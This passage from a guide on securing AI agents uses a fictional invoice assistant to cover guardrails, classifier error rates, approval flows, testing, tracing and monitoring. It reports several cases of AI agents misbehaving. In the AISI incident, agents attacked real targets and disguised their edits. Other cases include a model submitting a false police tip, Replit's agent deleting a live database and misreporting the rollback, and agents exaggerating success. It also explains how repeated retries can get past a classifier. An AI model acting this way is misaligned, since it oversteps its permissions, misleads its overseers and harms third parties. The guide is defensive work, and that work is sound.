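| OpenAI approval | Tools the developer marks | Before the call | Still applies |
| LangChain "before agent" check | The request | Once, before the agent starts | Each agent needs its own |
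| LangChain "after agent" check | The final answer | Once, after the tools have run | Each agent needs its own |
| LangChain approval | Tools on the developer's list | Before the call | Each agent needs its own |

In the invoice assistant, an OpenAI input guardrail would inspect the clerk's "Process this morning's invoices" but not the supplier's email, which arrives later as a tool result. OpenAI's *Guardrails* also warns that in the default mode, tools may already have run by the time the guardrail triggers. A LangChain "after agent" check could also act too late, blocking the assistant's summary of a fraudulent payment after the money has gone.

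OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes a broader approach, an add-on for LangChain agents that runs checks before and after every model call, including the steps between tool calls.

LangChain's approval list has a risky default, because a tool with no entry runs without approval. If a developer creates a refund tool and forgets to add it to the list, the assistant can issue refunds without human approval. A few lines of code could prevent this by stopping the assistant from starting until every tool has an entry.

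Checks can also break. OpenAI publishes a separate package of ready-made guardrails, and its *Quickstart* says that if one can't run, for example because someone mistyped a model's name, the software by default continues as if the guardrail had found nothing. The documentation calls this "fail-safe", although it removes the protection. A strict setting raises an error instead. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to *fail closed*, which means blocking the action when a review times out or is unavailable. The invoice assistant should likewise block payments it can't check. It should also alert a clerk, because an outage could otherwise leave a day's invoices unpaid without anyone noticing.

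### How often classifiers are wrong

Anthropic has published detailed error rates for *auto mode*, a Claude Code setting in which classifiers replace most approval requests. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes which actions the classifier judges. File reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an outside test in which 36.8% of actions fell outside its scope. Other calls go through two stages:

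1. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
2. If it would block the call, it considers the same call again, this time reasoning before it decides.

On 10,000 everyday calls by Anthropic's staff, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions that exceeded what users had authorised, it raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but counted weak evidence as consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), which doesn't clearly permit it to overwrite the project's history.

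Independent researchers found much higher error rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on software operations tasks with vague requests. In one, the user asked an agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, without specifying that it should delete only the user's own. Claude Code's checker approved 54% of out-of-scope actions and blocked 37% of authorised ones. The corresponding figures were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code.

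For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned, so the checkers' high miss rates were largely due to missing information. When the researchers added a statement of whose objects the agent could change and where, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked 2% to 3% of authorised ones. Agents given these statements proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. However, the statements came from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user's instructions would probably be less complete.

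More capable models did not solve the problem, and they missed slightly more in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code blocks any action that receives no verdict. In another set of tests, false alarms rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 legitimate actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds results from planted dangerous commands and from synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Together, the tests give very different error rates for the same product:

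| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday calls by Anthropic's staff | Not measured | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Synthetic data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not measured |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% (12% before) | Not measured |
| Planted dangerous commands | 11% of 1,053 | Not measured |
| Real actions beyond what users authorised | 17% of 52 | Not measured |
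| Vague requests (Yang and colleagues) | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| The same actions with the scope stated (Yang and colleagues) | 8% of 24 | 2% |

The tests used different versions of the software, but the spread in results probably depends more on how obvious the danger was. Chance also accounts for some of the spread. When Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's checker judge the same 24 actions three times under the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

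An agent may also get several tries. When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands over to a person. If each try had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent that ignored the instruction would get a bad action through within three tries 43% of the time. Repeated tries at the same action are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure may be lower. An attacker who adapts to the classifier could succeed more often, as adaptive attackers have against many published defences.

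### Adding a second check

Suppose two guardrails each miss 10% of hostile emails. If their misses are independent, both miss

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

or 1% of the emails. If they miss the same emails, 10% still get through, and the second guardrail adds nothing. For cases in between, let $m$ be the miss rate of each guardrail and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

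With $m = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is 5.5%. Of 1,000 hostile emails, 55 would get past these guardrails, compared with 10 if the guardrails were independent and 100 if they were identical.

Anthropic's study of planted commands shows how little a second check can add. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among the usual approval requests, and auto mode judged the same commands. The published counts imply this breakdown:

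| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode missed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone missed 116 commands (11.0%). If commands had also needed the testers' approval, 110 (10.4%) would still have gone through. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, so the two missed the same commands more often than they would have if their misses were independent.

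False alarms accumulate as well. If two guardrails each block 5% of legitimate calls independently, together they block nearly 10%.

Guardrails are more likely to be independent if they receive different information. In Claude Code, one check scans tool results for planted instructions, while the action classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Hostile text in a web page therefore can't reach the action classifier directly, but the classifier may also lack facts it needs. Yang and colleagues ran a common test procedure with nine models. Checkers given the permitted scope but not the tool results missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, because a cancellation command may contain only an ID number. When the checkers also received the tool results, they missed 4%.

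The invoice assistant can avoid much of this trade-off. Ordinary code can look up the supplier, the order and the date of the last account change, and give the classifier those facts but not the email.

### What the approver sees

The sample approval prompt in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* shows the agent's name, the tool's name and the raw arguments. For a payment, the finance manager would get "schedule_payment", an invoice number, order 4471 and 4800. Nothing there would reveal that the supplier's account changed last week. A more useful screen might look like this:

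```
Pay £4,800 to Harlow Paper
order 4471:    £4,800 in total, nothing paid so far
account:       verified 6 days ago, replacing an older one
request from:  email 88214, sender unconfirmed
why you:       £7,200 to Harlow in seven days (limit £5,000)
```

Code should fill in every line of the approval request from the company's records. If the model wrote the explanation, an email that controlled the model could also control what the manager reads.

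Approval also has to be a step in the framework. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that models merely instructed to require approval let most dangerous operations through.

### Whether the approved action is the one that runs

An approval protects the company only if the framework then does what the manager approved. In staged tests of Claude Code, Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, found that what ran often went beyond what the user had approved, even without an attacker. Ordinary features of approval software can cause similar mismatches:

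- *Matching by position.* By default, LangChain collects all pending calls into one list and expects the decisions in the same order. If the approval screen sorts payments by amount and returns the answers in that order, a rejection can land on the wrong payment. A newer mode matches each decision to its call by ID, and LangChain recommends it for new agents.
- *Conditions that change.* A LangChain developer can require approval only when a condition holds, but the framework tests the condition again when the run resumes. Suppose the assistant pays Harlow £3,000 on Thursday and requests another £2,400 on Friday. The seven-day total is over £5,000, so the run pauses. If the manager rejects the payment a week later, Thursday's payment no longer counts towards the total. The condition is now false, so LangChain ignores the rejection and runs the payment tool.
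- *Standing approvals.* OpenAI's framework has an option to keep approving the same tool for the rest of the run. If the approval screen offers this option and the manager picks it for the first payment of the morning, it also covers every later payment in that run.

The payment server can prevent all three if it checks the manager's approval itself and records each rejection, so that no later call can pay a rejected invoice without a new decision.

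### Three hundred requests a day

Suppose the assistant asks for approval before every tool call and makes 300 calls a day. A reviewer who takes 20 seconds per call will spend 100 minutes a day on approvals, and 20 seconds isn't enough time to check an order or phone a supplier.

People also pay less attention as approval requests accumulate. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they seem to look more closely at decisions about the direction of the work, though some of those rejections must be matters of taste. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips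 permission requests.

Enforced limits can remove most of the requests. With an invented but plausible mix of calls, the day might look like this:

| Type of call | Calls a day | What controls it | Requests left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox reads and order lookups | 130 | Tools that can't change records or send data out | 0 |
| Payments within the limits | 90 | The payment server's rules | 0 |
| Payments over the weekly limit | 6 | The finance manager | 6 |
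| Routine emails to suppliers | 60 | A fixed template that code fills from the supplier's own orders | 0 |
| Other emails to suppliers | 14 | A clerk | 14 |

A reviewer could spend two minutes on each of the remaining 20 requests, six times as long as before, and still finish in 40 minutes. The other 280 calls run without approval, so the 90 payments that nobody reviews could include a matching invoice for goods that were never delivered. A reviewer spending 20 seconds on that invoice would probably have missed the problem too.

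An agent can also make fewer approval requests by working on a private copy and asking once, before its changes take effect. *Aegis OS* (2026) simulated this with 50 coding tasks of 30 tool calls each. Asking once per task, at the final step, cut the number of requests by 94%. The simulation involved no real users. A single approval also covers everything the agent did in the task. If the finance manager approved 90 payments as one batch, they could easily miss a bad one.

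### Replacing people with automated review

Anthropic's figures are strong evidence for automating approval. Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and its performance did not decline over a session. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

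The study may understate how well people can review requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs, and a finance manager reviewing six payments of company money would have more reason to be careful. The comparison of real sessions covers only flagged ones, and users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so other differences between the users could explain part of the gap. Anthropic also sells the product. Even so, the results would have to be very wrong for a person clicking through hundreds of requests to do better than the classifier.

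Yang and colleagues' checkers did badly when the rule existed only in the user's head, which suggests a different reason to keep people involved. A clerk may know that the company never agreed to new payment terms, or that a delivery was short, but a classifier can use only what someone has written down. The company should state such rules in advance where it can, because automated review will then work better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

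For the invoice assistant, once the company has measured what a classifier misses, the classifier could check all 14 unusual emails and pass only the doubtful ones to a clerk. The finance manager should keep reviewing the six large payments. Before approving one, the manager should confirm with the warehouse that the goods arrived, which would catch some of the false bills that match an order.

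## Testing the assembled system

Even if each of the invoice assistant's safeguards works as designed, the company still won't know how often the whole assistant pays the wrong amount or sends a supplier something it shouldn't. The model's developer will have published safety results, but it tested the model with its own prompts and tools.

### The same model in different frameworks

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in five coding-agent frameworks, for 51 combinations in total. Each of its 212 tasks contains a trap, such as a malicious software package. A task counted as harmful if the agent did the damage in any of four runs. The model GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of tasks in the minimal framework Mini-SWE-agent and on 77.0% in OpenAI's Codex. It passed 96.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks in both frameworks, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the lower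 harm rate.

Part of the gap may come from Codex's system prompt, which tells the model to keep going until it has completely resolved the request. In one Codex run, a user asked another model, Kimi-K3, to let anyone download internal support files without logging in. In its reasoning, the model wrote that this would expose customer data and raised the option of pausing, but then it cited the instruction to work autonomously and published the change. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. A line such as "finish every invoice before you stop" could likewise lead the invoice assistant to carry on despite a risk it has identified. Feng and colleagues had switched off approvals and Codex's sandbox, so their figures don't describe Codex with those protections on.

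Moving from an open-source agent to the model developer's own can make one model better at following rules and another worse. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored how well agents kept to rules about tools, records and information, with 1 as a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.34 in the open-source agent OpenClaw and 0.43 in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 in OpenClaw but 0.34 in OpenAI's Codex, where it also took many more actions and so had more chances to break a rule.

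Some apparent framework effects are noise. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured task success, not safety, and found that swapping a coding agent's framework changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one, apart from a few pairings of model and framework. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put safety questions to six models directly and through three kinds of framework. Two kinds changed the average score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question among several model calls, lowered it by 7.3 points, probably because splitting the questions dropped their multiple-choice options. On questions that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear, this third kind lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

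Those questions called for written answers. According to *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), models that fully complied with a policy in text could break it once they had working tools, even with the same prompts and policies. The company therefore has to test its own combination of model, prompt, tools and memory.

### Replacing the model with worst-case outputs

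Testing should start without a model. To check the enforced properties, the tester replaces the model with a script that makes the most harmful calls the tester can think of, then uses ordinary software tests to check what reached the bank or left the company.

| Scripted output | Result the test requires |
|---|---|
| A payment call with an extra "account" field | No money goes to that account |
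| Two payments for one invoice at the same moment | One payment in the queue |
| A payment, a crash before the software saves the result, then the same payment | One payment at the bank |
| A payment over the weekly limit, with "the finance manager approved this" in the arguments | The payment waits for the real approval |
| An email to Harlow Paper that contains Dale Paper's prices | The email doesn't leave |
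| A request to run a shell command | The framework refuses it |

These tests take little enough time and compute to run after every edit. A single failure disproves the property, so there is no need to measure a failure rate. The tests cover only the cases that somebody wrote, so a reviewer still has to read the code even when they all pass.

The tests should also make the other controls fail on purpose. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes fault-injection software that can override a guardrail's verdict. If the tester forces the classifier to return "safe" and a payment then reaches an unverified account, the supposed guarantee depended on the classifier.

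Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested an agent runtime by replaying 96 saved model responses, crashing the software at chosen points, and comparing the runtime's records with those of the system it was changing. In 200 crash and replay trials, the full design never repeated an action, whereas each of three simpler designs repeated 117. Another version, which didn't check with the outside system after a crash, produced no duplicates, but in all 100 trials that crashed just after an action, it couldn't establish whether the action had happened. A tester who counted only duplicate payments would have passed that version, even though it would have left invoices stuck. The full design handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, which hardly matters for an office that pays a hundred invoices a day.

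Many agent developers test this layer lightly. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular open-source agents and found that the existing tests ran, on average, only 44% of the lines of code that depend on model output. Coverage ranged from 5% in one agent to 93% in another. When the researchers planted small artificial bugs in that code, the tests caught 34% of them. The researchers' own test generator found 122 real bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. A company choosing an agent should probably run the same measurements on it, which takes an afternoon or so.

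Tests without a live model can't distinguish a safeguard that helps from one that triggers without helping. *Mingbird* (2026) makes this point about the 628 tests of a small agent framework, which run without a live model.

### Normal tasks, then faulty tools

With a live model, the tester should begin with ordinary invoices, because an assistant that never paid anybody would pass every fraud test. Feng and colleagues pair each trap with a harmless twin and score safety only on tasks whose twin succeeded in all four runs. The company can copy this by pairing each forged invoice with a genuine one that has the same layout and a similar amount.

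The tester should check the payment queue as well as the assistant's closing message, and the steps as well as the outcome. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) ran LangGraph and CrewAI agents on tasks in the software platform GitLab. In 318 of 1,879 runs, the agent produced the right files but failed other requirements, and in 311 of those it had skipped material it was supposed to read. An invoice assistant that pays £4,800 without looking up the order may be right only because the invoice happened to be correct.

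An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. One group of tasks in *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains no hostile text, only a reasonable request and several ways to carry it out, some of them reckless. For example, an agent might reset a whole database when a small change would do. In the invoice tests, one bill might cover three orders. The assistant could ask a clerk, or it could charge the whole bill to the one order with enough money left.

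The company should next test how the system handles faults in its tools. *AgentCheck* (2026) reports tests of five agent set-ups under twelve kinds of fault. The agents passed about 92% of the tests in which a tool failed outright, but only about 48% of those in which it returned bad data. This fits the silent failures that users of agent frameworks report. As well as the usual timeouts, the fault tests should therefore include an order lookup that returns last month's price, another supplier's order or nothing. They should also vary how long faults last, because retrying is the right response to only some faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a fault injector that produces permanent, temporary and intermittent faults based on incidents from 1,774 MCP repositories.

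Adding advice to the prompt of an agent that gives up after a fault can help or hurt, so developers should not assume that it works. Gupta compared a message listing the agent's unfinished steps with a neutral reminder to take another turn. GPT-4o mini's success rate was 65.7% with the reminder and 57.4% with the advice. In all 20 pairs of runs where only the advised agent failed, it quit after GitLab's interface returned an error with an instruction to wait one or five seconds. It may have quit because the advice ended by telling it to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked. Results for two other old models were inconclusive, but in a separate experiment with the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the advised agent did worse in 17 pairs of runs and better in none. A revised recovery policy, which also gave the agent information it had lacked, later raised GPT-4o mini's correct results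 from 72 to 82 out of 96.

### Hostile inputs and long runs

AgentDojo's planted instructions are one source of hostile tests. Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of harm and look for evidence of it in what the agent did:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Evidence of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER (Hu and colleagues) | 716, in sandboxed software projects | Commands the agent ran and changes to files and data | All 13 models violated safety in more than 54% of cases |
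| HarnessAudit (Liu and colleagues) | 210, in eight fields including finance | Logs of tool calls, records and messages that the agent can't see | Average rule-keeping scores from 0.34 to 0.77 |
| V3AST-Bench (Feng and colleagues) | 212, each with a harmless twin | Programs that inspect files, databases and receiving servers | Harm on 18.7% to 97.7% of tasks, depending on model and framework |

The researchers chose tasks with traps in them, and Feng and colleagues revised theirs to try to make a small model fall for each one, so these rates don't estimate how often an agent does harm in everyday work. The rates also depend on how harm is counted. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code did harm on 20.9% of tasks in at least one of four runs. Its rate per run could be anywhere from 5.2%, if each of those tasks went wrong once, to 20.9%, if they went wrong every time.

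Ten of the 11 models in that study did worse when the attack came through files, search results or other material than when it came from the user. The invoice assistant mostly faces attacks that come through such material.

In its own hostile tests, the company should count the harmful actions the model attempts separately from those that succeed. If the payment server blocks 40 attempts to pay an unverified account, no money is lost, but the model has followed the instructions in 40 hostile emails. It might follow the 41st using a tool with weaker protection, such as the one for sending email.

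Long runs come last because they are slow and their failures are hard to trace. Liu and colleagues found that violations increased with the number of actions an agent took. This could happen even if the rate of violations stayed constant, since every action is another chance to break a rule. A tester can check whether the rate rises by comparing violations per action early and late in a run.

Long runs also test memory, which short tests exclude by design. *HarnessRisk* (2026), for example, describes a benchmark of 128 cases that resets the workspace and all saved state before each case. For the invoice assistant, the tester could replay a month of email in order, keeping the assistant's notes throughout, plant a false claim about Harlow's bank on day 3, and send Harlow's invoice on day 20.

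### What repeated runs can show

Suppose the assistant handles an invoice correctly 90% of the time. If runs are independent, the chance that it gets the same invoice right in all of eight runs is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

This assumes that every invoice is equally hard. If the assistant always succeeds on 90% of invoices and always fails on the rest, its average is still 90%, but it handles 90% of invoices correctly all eight times. The company would much prefer this pattern, because it can learn which invoices fail and send them to a clerk.

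Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For a task with success rate $p$, they define consistency as $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. At a 90% success rate, consistency is 0.64. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one for general research tasks and one for customer service, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions and injected tool faults.

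Over the 24 months that the models span, accuracy improved much faster than reliability. Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others. Most handled the injected faults well, which were mainly outright errors, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. The invoice tests should therefore include "Clear the invoice inbox" as well as "Process this morning's invoices". In customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, though the newest models broke far fewer rules.

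The study has clear limits. Only 26 customer-service tasks remained after the researchers excluded faulty ones, and each benchmark used a single framework. A language model judged the violations, and the tests did not include attacks on the agents. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the best models of late 2026 may well do better.

Rare failures need a different calculation. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the clean runs leave plausible at 95% confidence:

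$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that rate allows in 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Three hundred clean runs would impress most managers, but they are compatible with 100 wrong payments in 10,000 invoices.

### Why the bounds fail in practice

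The formula treats test runs as independent draws from the invoices the company will receive. Running 30 invoices ten times each is not equivalent to testing 300 different invoices. The repeats show how much the model's output varies, but they can't show whether the assistant misreads a layout that isn't among the 30. The invoices also change as new suppliers arrive, old ones change their invoicing software, and the first credit note in euros comes in. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time for this sort of reason.

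Attackers break the assumptions on purpose. Even if each try is independent and has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then resend the email that worked, which may succeed nearly every time and may also work on other companies that run the same assistant. The 1% average would still be correct for the emails in the test, but it wouldn't predict how often real attacks succeed.

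Developers can accidentally weaken the bounds by fixing each failure and rerunning the same 300 cases until all of them pass, because the clean result then describes only those cases. They should keep a second set of cases that nobody looks at while making changes.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it has worked out that it is being tested. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent that thinks its performance is being tested may finish the task at the expense of safety, while one that thinks its safety is being tested may refuse things it would normally do. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns in its guidance that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Neither source measures the size of the effect, so a tester can't easily correct for it.

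It helps to remove obvious clues that the assistant is being tested, such as "Test Supplier Ltd" in the inbox or fake invoices that lack the smudges and odd page breaks of real ones. A better check is to run the assistant on copies of live email, with its payments and replies going to a dummy system, and compare how it behaves there and in the tests. If it is noticeably more careful in the tests, the company should trust the results from the live copies. The scripted tests of enforced properties avoid this problem because they contain no model.

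### What to retest after a change

The scripted tests should run after every change, and the live tests depend on what changed:

| Change | Live tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model, including a new version under the same name | All of them |
| System prompt | Normal tasks, faults and hostile inputs |
| Tool, tool description or permission | Tasks that use the tool and hostile inputs, after a new check of what the tools can do together |
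| Framework version | Pausing, resuming and approvals, then a sample of everything else in case default prompts changed |
| Memory or summarising | Long runs |
| Classifier or judge | Its misses and false alarms, then hostile inputs |

A new model can be much safer than the old one or only slightly safer. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 did harm on 52.8% of Feng and colleagues' tasks and Opus 4.8 on 20.9%. In Codex, GPT-5.5 did harm on 70.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 63.6%. The company can't assume that a new model will be safer on its own tasks. It also may not know that the model has changed. Xu cautions that the model names in the study's records don't prove which revision answered. Where a provider offers dated versions, the company should pin one and log it with every call.

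To compare two versions, the tester should run both on the same cases, including a fresh run of the old version, because some outcomes change without any edit. Small counts can mislead. If the old version failed 0 times in 300 runs and the new one failed 3 times in 300, chance alone would put all three failures in the same version about a quarter of the time. The developer will probably learn more from reading those three runs than from the totals.

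If the main model is unavailable, a router may automatically send the next call to a fallback model, perhaps halfway through processing an invoice. The fallback model may lack part of the history. Feng and colleagues did not run Claude models in Codex or GPT models in Claude Code because each framework drops the other family's hidden reasoning when it replays a conversation. Testers should therefore run every fallback model from the start of a task and also switch to it in the middle of one.

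An overall average can hide a weak fallback model. Suppose the main model obeys 0.5% of hostile emails, the fallback obeys 10%, and the fallback handles 2% of the traffic. The combined rate is 0.69%, which looks tolerable. But an attacker can wait for an outage, or cause one by flooding the inbox until the company hits its usage limit, and then 10% of hostile emails will succeed. Until a fallback has passed the same tests as the main model, invoices should wait in the queue, with an alert to a clerk when one is nearly due.

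The Australian guidance also recommends having a way to roll back to a version known to behave well. The company should save the model version, prompt, tool definitions and framework version together. If it restores last month's prompt but keeps this month's model, it is running a combination that nobody has tested.

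## Monitoring, stopping and recovering

The company can return to last month's version of the invoice assistant only after someone notices that this month's version is misbehaving. Whether anyone notices depends on what the system records and who reads those records. After that, the damage depends on how quickly someone can stop the assistant.

### Following one payment through the system

A *trace* records one request as it passes through the parts of a system. It consists of *spans*, which each cover one operation, such as a model call or a database query. A span records the operation's start and end times, its outcome and the operation that triggered it. Many developers produce traces with OpenTelemetry, an open-source set of software libraries and naming conventions.

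The assistant and the payment server may run on different machines, so their spans need a shared identifier. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines a header that each service sends to the next:

```
traceparent: 00-7c1e0b52d94f4a6e8b3f10c2a95d6e47-3fa94c1b70e2d586-01
```

The four parts are the version of the format, the trace ID, the ID of the caller's span, and flags. Here "01" means that the caller may be recording this trace. For an invoice from Harlow Paper, the identifier travels like this:

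1. The application creates the trace ID when the run starts.
2. The framework opens a span under that ID for each model call and each tool call.
3. When the model requests a payment, the framework sends the header along with the request to the payment server.
4. The payment server opens its own span with the same trace ID and records the framework's span as its parent.

A search for the trace ID then returns the whole sequence:

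```
process invoice HP-1093
  model call: extract order and amount
  tool call: look_up_order (4471)
  tool call: schedule_payment
    payment server: check rules
    payment server: send request to bank
```

To support an investigation, the spans should also contain the model version, the arguments of each call, the rule that allowed or refused the call, and the name of anyone who approved it. Tracing software often leaves out prompts and answers because they may contain private data. The company can store them separately and restrict access to them.

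Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. If this one keeps 1%, there is a 99% chance that the trace of a single fraudulent payment will be discarded, so it should keep the trace of every run that can move money. A run that waits a week for the finance manager may also resume under a new trace ID. Recording the invoice number on every span lets a reviewer connect the two traces. A trace ID does not prove who sent a request, since any caller can copy it.

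### Where the trace ends

A trace covers only services that report spans. The payment server can record that the bank accepted a request, but the trace doesn't show whether a fraudster has since moved the money on. A thief who made a payment from another machine with a stolen bank credential would leave no spans. The company would find that payment only by comparing the bank's statement with its own traces.

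A trace may include the model's written reasoning, which is weak evidence of why the model acted. On September 9, 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In July, Anthropic had reported, based on the models' written reasoning, that they apparently attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. In September it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their reasoning alone.

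Its researchers had tried a better method, *resampling*. They restarted Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in the record, edited the evidence it saw, and checked whether its actions changed. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company could run the same experiment on the invoice assistant only if it has saved the exact context and can still call the same model version.

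An agent's closing summary can be misleading too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to search 8,600 real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the review of their work. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had noted in its reasoning that it had removed one. Severe exaggeration occurred in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and severe weakening of review in 1.9%. In sessions at Transluce, the research organisation behind the study, the rates were 0.1% and zero. The gap suggests that neither pair of rates would predict those at another company.

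### How long it took to notice

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

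In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant.

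The actions took place between July 25 and July 28. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. A monitor built to watch this evaluation as it ran could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner, but AISI did not have one.

Anthropic took far longer to detect some less dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

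On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up tip through a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming to have seen someone near the scene. The model had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam and never forwarded. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the rest of the timeline, partly from other news reports. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The police learned of it on October 7 by most accounts, or October 8 by Anthropic's, and called the delay unacceptable.

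The instructions for that task prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A list of prohibitions will nearly always have such a gap. A network rule that let the agent read pages but send nothing would have blocked the tip even if nobody had foreseen it. Timely review was also missing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

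OpenAI also reported an isolation failure in July 2026, in which models got out of a test environment and into another company's systems, according to Fortune (2026).

### A deleted database

An agent can do serious damage in ordinary use as well. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By Lemkin's public account, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to change nothing during a freeze. It then reported that a rollback could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

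The freeze was only text in the model's context, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation and no credential for the live database, an agent that ignored the freeze could have destroyed only test data. A less stubborn user might have believed the false report about the rollback and given up on recovering the data.

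### Faults in the framework and faults in conduct

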